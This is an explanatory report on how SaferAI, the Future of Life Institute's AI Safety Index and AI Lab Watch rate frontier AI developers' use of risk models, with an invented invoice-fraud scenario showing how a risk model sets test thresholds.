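# How outside ratings judge whether AI developers base their risk assessments on explicit risk models

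## What do these ratings measure, and what is a risk model?

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and most of them publish plans for keeping those models from contributing to severe harm, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack. Since 2024, several outside groups have graded the companies on those plans. SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, scores companies on risk management. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives them letter grades in its AI Safety Index. AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, scores a broad set of safety practices.

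The ratings cover many topics, including whistleblowing and military contracts in FLI's case. One part of them concerns the reasoning behind a company's safety tests: how it decided which dangers to test for and how bad a result would have to be to matter. A risk model is that reasoning written out. The raters look for signs, mostly in public documents, that a developer has a risk model and uses it. FLI also surveys companies but cannot verify their answers.

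### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The main document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares these policies, dates the first one to September 2023.

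In most frameworks, the company's central promise is to strengthen safeguards or halt if a model reaches a specified level of ability, called a capability threshold. The company tests its models to see whether they have reached it. Under its framework, for instance, OpenAI may not release to users a model that reaches the "High" threshold in biology until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risk. METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks. They most often concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

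Companies wrote most of these documents because they had promised governments to do so. On 21 May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organizations had agreed to voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text, kept in a policy archive as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how the company had arrived at those thresholds, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. The term "risk model" does not appear in the commitments, but it is hard to see how a company could supply the explanation and the examples without something like one.

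Four more companies signed later, and twelve of the twenty eventually published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Some were late; xAI's final version came out in August 2025, half a year after the French summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) lists six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

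### A risk model in miniature

In this example of fraud, all the numbers are invented. A gang of five people writes to companies in the name of their suppliers and asks the accounts department to send the next payment to a new bank account. The gang first finds out who supplies whom and who pays the bills. One member then writes to the clerk and answers questions for a week or two, always sounding like the supplier. The clerk pays, and the gang moves the money on before the bank can recall it.

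Working by hand, the gang runs 1,000 of these correspondences a year. Two percent end in a payment and the banks recall half of those, which leaves ten payments of $40,000, or $400,000 a year. The correspondence is the slow step because it takes a fluent and patient writer. Suppose an AI system can do the writing, so that the same five people can run 50,000 correspondences a year. At the old success rate they would keep 500 payments, or $20 million. But they have only enough bank accounts to move 100 payments a year, so the loss would be limited to $4 million unless the AI system helps with that step too. If there is a 50% chance that such a gang adopts the system in a given year, the expected extra loss is half of the $3.6 million increase, or $1.8 million.

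A risk model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to a given harm, ideally with likelihoods and severity. The gang's path is one risk scenario within such a model, meaning a concrete path that specifies who acts, how the AI system helps, and what harm results. A fuller risk model of fraud would include more scenarios, such as a lone swindler who courts victims on dating sites, or an employee who uses the system against his own firm. Developers usually say "threat model". METR defines threat models as plausible pathways from AI systems to catastrophic harm. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI developers, similarly defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialize. It uses the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning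 in cybersecurity.

Nearly every number in the example is a guess. A real risk model would also contain many guesses, though they would come from people who know the field. Writing them down lets others dispute them. A fraud investigator who thinks gangs can open unlimited accounts would object to the cap of 100 payments, and if she is right, the $4 million figure rises to $20 million.

The developer can also use the risk model to decide what to test. The AI system helps at the correspondence step, so a useful test would have unskilled operators use it for two weeks to try to get payments from people playing accounts clerks. The test would count how many conversations each operator can keep going and how many end in payment. A second group of operators would do the same without the system. The developer can calculate the threshold from its risk tolerance, the most risk it says it will accept.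 Suppose that is $1 million of expected extra loss a year. With a one-in-two chance of uptake and $40,000 a payment, that allows 50 payments on top of the original ten. If the gang still gets one payment per hundred correspondences, 60 payments would take 6,000 correspondences, six times what it managed by hand. The AI system has therefore reached the threshold if operators using it keep up six times as many conversations as the second group, at the same success rate.

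A developer might instead take a ready-made benchmark, such as a multiple-choice quiz on how phishing works, and report that its new model scores 90% where the old one scored 70%. The gang already knows how phishing works. The 20-point gain doesn't show how many letters it can write in a year, and the score can't be converted into a sum of money. The score could overstate or understate the risk, since a model could fail the quiz and still write large numbers of letters. Benchmarks are still useful because they cost little and allow comparison between models, and a jump in the score can be a reason to run the expensive test. An existing benchmark may even be the right test if somebody has checked it against the steps of a scenario and can explain which step it measures.

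Scenarios also affect how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities. Under the European Commission's chapter, testers must be at least as skilled at this as the misusers in the relevant risk scenario, so they need a scenario to know how much skill is required.

### Four questions to keep apart

When a rater writes that a company is weak on risk modeling, the complaint could be any of several things. It helps to ask separately:

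1. Does a risk model exist?
2. Has the developer published it?
3. Has the developer described its method, that is, who built the risk model, from what evidence, and how they estimated the likelihoods?
4. Do the tests and thresholds follow from it?

The answers can differ within one company. In its framework, OpenAI commits to develop and maintain a threat model for each category of risk it tracks, and an internal safety group reviews and approves these models. That is decent evidence on the first question and a little on the third, but it leaves the second open because a company can maintain a threat model without publishing it. A developer that published the fraud scenario above in full but kept reporting the phishing quiz would pass on publication and fail on the last question. That question arguably matters most for safety, because a risk model doesn't protect anyone unless it changes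 a test or a threshold.

A company can have good reasons not to publish a risk model. A detailed pathway to a biological weapon, for example, is partly a set of instructions. Under the AGORA text of the Seoul commitments, companies owe the public transparency except where it would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. The absence of a published risk model is therefore only weak evidence that a company doesn't have one.

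### The raters and their editions

In 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published a forerunner of the current ratings, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six companies' safety policies against 42 practices that the British government had recommended. Anthropic scored highest, with 82%.

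SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. A second edition followed on 17 July 2025, with 65 criteria scored from 0 to 100%, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported the next day. The paper by Stelling and colleagues, which covers all twelve published frameworks, appeared in December 2025 and in revised form in March 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. For the 2024 ratings, its researchers considered everything a company had made public, including research papers and system cards (the reports that developers publish with a model, describing its tests and safeguards). For the later editions they read only the safety framework, so a risk model that appears only in a system card gets no credit. They reason that a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a system card may record something the company did once, and that companies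 which publish a great deal would otherwise have an advantage.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published four editions of its *AI Safety Index*, in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. A panel of outside experts grades each company from A+ to F in several domains, including safety frameworks and the tests companies have actually run. For the frameworks domain, the 2026 edition takes its indicators from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though FLI's own panel does the scoring. Agreement between FLI and SaferAI about a company's framework is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between groups that had worked separately.

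AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025, so it doesn't cover the frameworks and models of 2026. Stein-Perlman also co-wrote the 2023 scoring.

| Rater | Editions | Material | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | October 2024; July 2025; paper of December 2025, revised March 2026; update of July 2026 | All public documents in 2024, safety frameworks since | Percentage |
| FLI | December 2024; July 2025; December 2025; July 2026 | Public documents and a company survey | Letter |
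| AI Lab Watch | Last updated September 2025 | Safety practices in general | Percentage |

Each score applies to a specific version of a document. The paper's score for Anthropic, for example, covers version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

### Where the grades meet the law

When SaferAI and FLI began rating companies, safety frameworks were voluntary and a bad grade did some damage to a company's reputation. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into legal requirements. Two of them matter most for risk models.

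The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, roughly those that come with the most capable models and could do large-scale damage. Providers can show compliance through a voluntary code of practice, finalized in July 2025. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, signatories have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance by other means. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

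The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out much the same sequence as the fraud example. Under Measure 2.2, signatories develop risk scenarios for each systemic risk they have identified. Under Measure 3.3, they build on those scenarios to carry out risk modeling, using methods that are at least state of the art. Under Measure 3.4, they estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" rather than a figure like the $1.8 million above. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate", so companies have considerable discretion over both. Adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the act.

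Signatories must give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, an unredacted copy of their framework. Under Measure 10.2, they have to publish a summarized version only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may leave out anything that would undermine their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. A company could therefore meet its European obligations with thorough risk models and still look poor to a rater who sees only the summary.

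California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025) and applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to write a framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The act defines this roughly as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Risk models and scenarios are not among the ten items the framework must contain. Developers may redact trade secrets and security matters, but they must describe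 what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit.

The California act therefore requires companies to publish their frameworks but does not call for the risk models behind them, while the European code calls for risk models but requires little publication. The California act also carries fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Because companies that commit to less in writing have less to violate, the act may make it riskier for them to adopt the specific commitments that raters reward.

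Raters have started to compare company practice with these rules. In the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers judged that company practice falls below the standard of the European code, and they named transparent threat modeling among the basic requirements that companies fail to meet. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gave its panel the relevant provisions of the code, of SB 53 and of newer state laws in New York and Illinois as background, but did not instruct the panel to grade by them. SaferAI's criteria also resemble parts of the code, but Stelling and colleagues leave matching the two to future work, so a low score on risk modeling does not show that a company has broken the law.

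## How does SaferAI score risk identification and risk modeling?

SaferAI rates how closely a company's safety framework matches one that SaferAI's own researchers wrote. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes how an AI developer should manage severe risks, using many methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The researchers wrote it partly because AI companies' own policies generally ignored the existing literature on risk management.

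### The source framework

The framework has four parts. In risk identification, a developer works out what could go wrong and how. In risk analysis and evaluation, it decides how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that a model is close to that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

A developer starts with known risks from published lists such as the AI Risk Repository. It may leave a risk out only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it should document why. The developer then searches for unlisted risks through open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of harms. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A developer might have assumed that a model could help with a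 biological weapon only through what it learned in training. If users can give the model many papers to read, it can also help by using papers it wasn't trained on, so the developer has to revise its risk model.

The last step is risk modeling. Campos and colleagues point to probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear power and aviation that combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a first event and follows what could happen next. For the payment fraud described earlier, it would start with a letter to the accounts clerk. The clerk pays (2%) or doesn't, and if the clerk pays, the bank recalls the money (half the time) or doesn't. Multiplying along the branch that ends in a loss gives 1%, or ten successful frauds per thousand correspondences. A fault tree works backward from the loss. The analyst lists everything the gang needed: the name of a real supplier, a patient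 writer, and a bank account to receive the money. Making this list would lead an analyst who had thought only about the writing to discover the shortage of bank accounts.

A developer can't pursue every scenario, so it should focus on the most severe and probable ones. It should also record its methods, the experts it consulted and the scenarios they found.

Risk models then connect the tests to the safeguards. Campos and colleagues use key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a set of tasks, as stand-ins for the level of risk. They use key control indicators, such as the share of attacks stopped, as stand-ins for how well the safeguards work. Fixing any two of the risk indicator, the control indicator and the risk tolerance determines the third. In the fraud example, a tolerance of $1 million allowed the gang 6,000 correspondences a year, six times what it managed by hand. If safeguards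 stopped half of all correspondences, the gang would have to attempt 12,000 to do the same damage, so the developer could set the threshold at twelve times the manual rate instead of six.

For real risks, Campos and colleagues suggest getting the numbers from a Delphi survey, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. For example, the experts might identify which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would make up a benchmark, and a score on it would correspond to a known change in risk. Most of this work doesn't require a finished model, so a developer can build its risk models and set its thresholds before the final training run, leaving only the measurements and red teaming for the weeks before release.

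### From framework to scores

Stelling and colleagues derived their 65 criteria from this framework and kept its four parts as dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score. Nine criteria belong to risk identification, and five of those concern risk modeling. For each criterion, the scorers compare a short checklist with the company's safety framework and choose one of seven values.

| Score | What the scorers found |
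|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare mention with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some sign that the company has begun to think about it, with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail and apparently mature practice |
| 100% | Exemplary practice in every respect |

The steps between scores are small near zero because SaferAI wanted to distinguish companies that omit a subject from those that at least mention it. In the middle of the scale, a single judgment changes a score by 25 points. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between 25% and 50% is not always clear and that reasonable evaluators might disagree about it.

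A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will", because readers can't hold the first company to anything. On some criteria, a company can make up for vague promises by having independent auditors verify what it does.

The scorers check whether a framework describes a process without judging the quality of that process, so a company could earn high marks for a precisely described risk modeling method that produces poor risk models.

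One researcher scored three of the dimensions, including risk identification, for all twelve companies, and a second scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency and sound reasoning, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This is a weaker check than having two people score the same document separately and comparing the results, because the reviewers started from existing scores. SaferAI does publish an explanation for each of the 780 scores (65 criteria for twelve companies), along with quotations from the company's framework and a suggestion for improvement, so a company that disputes a score can point to the sentence it thinks SaferAI misread.

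### What changed after 2024

In its first ratings, in October 2024, SaferAI graded six companies from 0 to 5 and reserved the label "strong" for scores above 4. Anthropic came first with 2.2, labeled "moderate", and xAI came last with 0 because it had published almost nothing about risk management (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*).

SaferAI's first ratings had only three dimensions: risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, its account of those ratings, SaferAI explains that it left out governance to avoid counting the same thing twice, because a company with good governance should already do better on everything else. It still planned to find a way to include governance, which now makes up a quarter of the score.

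SaferAI also switched from scoring all of a company's public documents to scoring only its safety framework. It wanted standing commitments and a fair comparison between companies. It also found that system cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company, which makes consistent scoring difficult.

Stelling and colleagues show why one-off reports are hard to credit by citing a 2022 research paper in which Anthropic described open-ended red teaming. If Anthropic's current framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether the company still does it or tried it once and stopped.

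The earlier and later scores aren't comparable because the scale, the dimensions and the evidence all changed. Anthropic's drop from 2.2 out of 5 (44%) to 34% in the later paper is therefore not evidence that its risk management got worse.

### What the criteria require

In July 2025, known risks counted for 40% of the dimension, unknown risks for 20% and risk modeling for 40%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification*, a score sheet for five companies. Stelling and colleagues describe in their appendix what a company must write to earn the marks.

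Half of SaferAI's score for known risks depends on which risks a company's framework covers. SaferAI expects the framework to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and loss of control through automated AI research, and to break loss of control down further, for instance into deception and self-replication. The other half depends on how well the company justifies omissions. A company can leave out a risk without penalty if it gives strong grounds, such as a scientific consensus, its own published analysis, or a review by named experts.

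A company earns marks for unknown risks by committing to look for unlisted risks before it releases a model. Testing by its own red team counts for 70% of this score and testing by outsiders for 30%. For both, the company's framework should state what expertise, time and access the testers get, and why that is enough.

**Risk modeling.** This score has three components:

- *Use and publication* (40%). The company has a risk model for every domain it covers and publishes it, with dangerous details removed. It should also publish the risk models it decided not to prioritize, and show that it looked systematically for pathways.
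- *Methodology* (40%). Most of this, 70%, is for a precisely defined method, such as event trees or fault trees, that breaks each pathway into measurable steps. Another 15% is for a rule that surprising test results lead to new risk modeling. The last 15% is for giving each scenario a probability and a severity, publishing them, and concentrating on the worst.
- *Third-party validation* (20%). Independent experts review the risk models and are accountable for the opinions they give. A company that has no outside review can get credit for explaining why.

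A score of 50% on the first component could mean that a company has risk models but doesn't publish them, or that it publishes them for only two of four domains. For this component, SaferAI also wants companies to publish their methodology, so a company that doesn't can lose marks for that twice.

The later paper keeps the same main weights and, in this dimension, changes only the criteria for unknown risks. The July sheet had five small ones, covering things like the testers' expertise and their access to the model. Stelling and colleagues merged these into two, one for internal and one for outside testing. They score one of the original five, a commitment not to interfere with outsiders' findings, only under risk treatment. The merger hardly affects the results, because OpenAI was the only one of the five companies on the July sheet to score above zero for unknown risks, and it scored 3%.

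### Two scores worked through

Meta had the highest risk modeling score on the July 2025 sheet. SaferAI gave it 90% for using and publishing risk models and 50% for third-party validation. For methodology, it got 75% for a precise method, 10% for using red-teaming results and 25% for prioritizing scenarios, which combine as follows:

0.70 × 75 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 25 ≈ 58%

The risk modeling score is then:

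0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 58 + 0.2 × 50 ≈ 69%

Meta did badly on the rest of the dimension, with 13% for known risks and nothing for unknown ones. Its score for risk identification as a whole was therefore much lower:

0.4 × 13 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 69 ≈ 33%

OpenAI got 75% for using and publishing risk models, one step below Meta on the scale, but only 10% for methodology and 10% for validation:

0.4 × 75 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 36%

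With 30% for known risks and 3% for unknown ones, it ended up at 27% for the dimension.

Meta scores 33 points higher than OpenAI in risk modeling. Methodology accounts for 19 of those points, validation for 8, and use and publication for 6. By SaferAI's assessment, then, the two companies differed mainly in how well they explained where their risk models came from. The gap does not mean that OpenAI had half as many risk models as Meta or kept twice as many secret.

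The table shows how much each criterion contributes to a company's overall score, along with the July 2025 scores of both companies.

| Criterion | Share of overall score | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks: coverage | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| Known risks: justified omissions | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Unknown risks: internal testing | 3.5% | 0% | 3% |
| Unknown risks: outside testing | 1.5% | 0% | 3% |
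| Risk models used and published | 4% | 90% | 75% |
| Method precisely defined | 2.8% | 75% | 10% |
| Red-teaming results used | 0.6% | 10% | 10% |
| Severe and probable risks prioritized | 0.6% | 25% | 10% |
| Third-party validation | 2% | 50% | 10% |

The five risk modeling criteria make up 10% of the overall score (40% of a dimension that is itself weighted at 25%). Meta's 69% on these criteria therefore added about 7 points to its overall score, and OpenAI's 36% added less than 4. A company with excellent safeguards and governance could do well overall without having written any risk scenarios, so readers who want to know about its risk models have to look up the sub-score.

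SaferAI also scores risk modeling under risk analysis and evaluation, where one criterion is whether a company uses it to show that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the risk below its tolerance. This criterion comes closest to testing whether the risk models affect what the company does. It carries about 3% of the overall score, less than a third of the weight given to having, publishing and validating the models.

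SaferAI chose the weights by its own judgment of what matters, but weighting the three components of risk modeling equally would leave the gap between Meta and OpenAI almost unchanged, with Meta at 66% and OpenAI at 32%. The scorers' judgments matter more. If SaferAI had placed OpenAI one step lower on use and publication, at 50%, OpenAI's risk modeling score would have dropped from 36% to 26%. Differences of ten points between companies may therefore reflect a single close scoring decision.

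### Does a yardstick from aviation and nuclear power fit?

In aviation, the US regulator requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. Engineers can work toward such a figure because they have decades of accident records and can test parts until they break. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted biological attacks, and developers replace their models every few months. The people in an AI risk scenario, unlike aircraft parts, may also change their plans when a safeguard gets in their way. A company could reasonably object that low scores against this standard only show that its field is young.

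SaferAI accepts much of this. Two of the researchers behind the ratings, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) with 27 others. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and write that low scores may be natural in such a new field. They chose it because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Chow that industries as different as nuclear power, biosafety and aviation rely on very similar principles.

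That explains why SaferAI chose the standard, but not whether AI companies could meet it. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* has a better argument, from the history of nuclear power. The first probabilistic estimates of reactor accidents were poor. But publishing them forced experts to show their methods, which outsiders then criticized, and both the estimates and the reactors improved. On this view, people in a young field have more reason to write down their guesses, because they have no other way to find out which are wrong.

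The same post describes a conversation SaferAI's staff say they have often had. One person thinks a company's safeguards are too weak, because in one scenario a model could help kill more than a million people. The other thinks the chance of that is about 5%, and finds this acceptable given the risks of doing nothing. They disagree about how likely the scenario is and how much risk is tolerable, and no test of the model would settle either point. A company that sets a capability threshold has taken a position on both, even if it hasn't written it down. This seems right whether or not AI models are like reactors.

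There are also reasons to ask more of AI companies than of older industries. Airlines and nuclear operators learned much of what they know from accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn that way, and that dangerous abilities may appear before anyone has built safeguards against them. If so, developers need to think through the scenarios in advance because they have no accident records to learn from.

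SaferAI also replies that companies could do much better by copying each other. It calculates a peer ceiling, the score a company would get by matching the best-scoring peer on every criterion. The main results put this ceiling at 51%, compared with a median score of 18% and a best score of 34%. The paper's abstract gives 54%. The difference comes from the risk analysis and evaluation dimension. The 51% figure uses OpenAI's score for the whole dimension, 28%, whereas combining the best score on each criterion gives 39%. The 54% figure looks correct under SaferAI's definition, but either figure is about three times the median.

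The ceiling for risk modeling is 49%, so the companies' own best work would take them about halfway to a full score. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that much of the shortfall is unrelated to how young the field is, because SaferAI can't tell whether a practice that works at one company would work at another, or whether companies keep the commitments it scored. The ceiling also changes when SaferAI rescores a framework. Meta scored 69% in July 2025, well above the present ceiling, but scores 41% in the paper.

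The argument fails for unknown risks because the highest score is 10%. No company has a good practice for the others to copy, so SaferAI can't use peers to show that the standard is achievable. It has to argue that developers ought to search for unlisted risks even though none has yet committed to a proper process for doing so.

How much the objection matters depends on the criterion. A company doesn't need accident records to publish a scenario, name the method it used or have outside experts review the result. Within risk modeling, only the criterion on prioritizing scenarios requires probabilities, and it accepts best estimates and makes up 6% of the risk modeling score. The criterion on method is more disputable, because event trees and fault trees work better for machines than for criminals who adapt, but SaferAI lists them as examples and would accept another structured method. It is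 therefore hard to blame a low risk modeling score on the criteria.

The objection is stronger against the criteria on risk tolerance, where full marks require a company to state the probability and severity of the harm it will accept. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a report by the European think tank CFG, says that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should do this for AI too, and ask companies to do it only because no regulator has. SaferAI is therefore marking companies down for not doing what is the state's job in other industries. The task is not impossible, though. On the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the companion sheet for that dimension, xAI scores 50% for a tolerance stated fully in numbers, while the other four companies score zero.

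Raters could base their standard on what AI companies have already promised instead of borrowing from other industries. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) does roughly this. It organizes its criteria around the Seoul commitments and proposes letter grades based partly on the evidence behind decisions such as the choice of threat models, but it doesn't grade any company. It also warns that a company could follow every currently recommended practice and still fall far short of the ideal framework, which might forbid training any frontier model until someone could formally verify its safety. SaferAI's standard could show such a gap, which a standard based on the industry's own practices would hide.

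### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote that SaferAI contributed to the process of writing the safety framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that SaferAI also grades. G42 scored 24%, third of the twelve companies, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

The one-sentence footnote leaves open how much SaferAI contributed, whether G42 paid for the help, and whether the same people later scored the framework. Even if everyone scored honestly, G42's rank is somewhat circular, because SaferAI presumably recommended the practices it believes in, and its criteria reward those same practices. The score may show that G42 took SaferAI's advice, which is good if the advice was good, but it is weak evidence that the criteria measure safety.

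G42's risk identification scores show no sign that SaferAI favored it. G42 scored 17% for that dimension, against a median of 16%, and 15% for risk modeling, less than half of Meta's score in the same paper. Its rank comes mostly from governance, where it scored 38%, second only to Anthropic.

The help also slightly affects the peer ceiling. SaferAI uses the ceiling to show what companies have managed on their own, but some of the best scores in it are G42's. G42 scores 90% for having a management committee on risk, while the next-highest company scores 25%. G42's score on that criterion raises the overall ceiling by about a point. On every risk modeling criterion, at least one other company scores as high as G42 or higher, so the ceiling for risk modeling would still be 49% without G42.

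Readers can check G42's scores, like any other company's, against the published quotations. But every reviewer of those scores was an author of the paper. SaferAI could have removed most of the doubt about the scores by having someone outside the organization score G42.

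## How does the FLI AI Safety Index grade the same work?

SaferAI scores a safety framework against dozens of criteria and combines the results. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives a panel of experts a file of evidence on each company and asks them for letter grades. The file covers much more than the safety framework, so the panel sees tests and practices that SaferAI leaves out. But FLI publishes no grade for risk modeling, so readers have to look in the file to learn about a company's risk models.

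### From evidence to letter grade

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) graded nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. It chose them mainly by how their models ranked in April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but FLI kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily in advanced research.

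FLI sorts its evidence under 37 indicators, each covering one practice or one fact about a company, and groups these into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests of the company's current flagship model |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The written policy on severe risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable systems |
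| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure and whistleblowing |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation |

FLI's staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, company policies, interviews, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. Sixteen of its 35 questions concern whistleblowing. For risk identification, the staff relied on the companies' published policies and cited them by page.

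FLI arranged the evidence in grading sheets, one for each domain. For every indicator, a sheet contains a definition, a short argument for why the practice matters, and a column of evidence for each company. FLI also added a summary of Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary policies than American ones and work more with government standards and draft rules. Without the summary, a panelist who knew only the American practice might grade Chinese companies too harshly.

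Seven people sat on the panel. David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng work at universities, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each member graded only the domains close to their expertise, so a domain's average may be based on fewer than seven grades.

Each panelist gave a company one letter grade for a whole domain rather than grading each indicator, and FLI did not assign weights to the indicators. In the Risk Assessment domain, one panelist could therefore base the grade mostly on outside testing, and another mostly on how hard the company had tried to draw out the model's abilities. Panelists could add a few sentences of explanation. FLI quotes some of these in its report but keeps the individual grades confidential.

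An A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4.0, an A- as 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F. FLI averages the panelists' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores, so Safety Frameworks, with four indicators, has the same weight as Information Sharing, with ten.

Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66. FLI reports this as a C+, although a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- is worth 2.7, so FLI appears to round down. Rounding also hides differences between companies within a domain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in Risk Assessment, but FLI reports that OpenAI leads.

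A single panelist can affect a company's grade in one domain but has limited influence on its overall grade. If four people grade a domain and one gives a company a D instead of a B, the company's score for that domain drops by half a point, which is more than one step on the letter scale. Its overall score drops by less than a tenth of a point.

### Tests in one domain, written commitments in another

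Two of the index's six domains are relevant to risk models. The panel grades the tests a company has carried out on its current flagship model under Risk Assessment, and the company's written commitments under Safety Frameworks.

This division lets an FLI panelist consider a risk model that appears only in a system card under Risk Assessment. SaferAI's later editions give no credit for such a model.

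Three of the six indicators in Risk Assessment concern a company's own testing:

- Dangerous capability evaluations, or whether the company tests for abilities that would help cause severe harm.
- Elicitation, or how openly the company describes its efforts to draw out the model's full abilities in those tests.
- Human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model adds to people's ability to do harm. The two-group test in the fraud example would be one.

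The other three cover whether independent experts review the company's evaluations, whether they can test the model before release, and whether the company pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards.

None of the six covers whether the company derived its tests from a risk model, but panelists can still learn something about this from the evidence. For the dangerous capability evaluations, FLI's staff recorded what each company concluded about its model and why, which tests it ran, and in some cases why it designed them that way. For example, the entry for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro lists red-teaming scenarios that experts designed and broke down by stage of attack. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone worked out the path to harm before choosing the test.

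The entry for Z.ai's model GLM-5 lists a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in real software. FLI's staff added that the score was unrelated to risk assessment. The score resembles the phishing quiz in the fraud example because Z.ai published it without tying it to any harm.

Panelists can also comment on the companies' choice of risks. One complained that the companies' focus was too narrow, with "no discussion of how risks are chosen".

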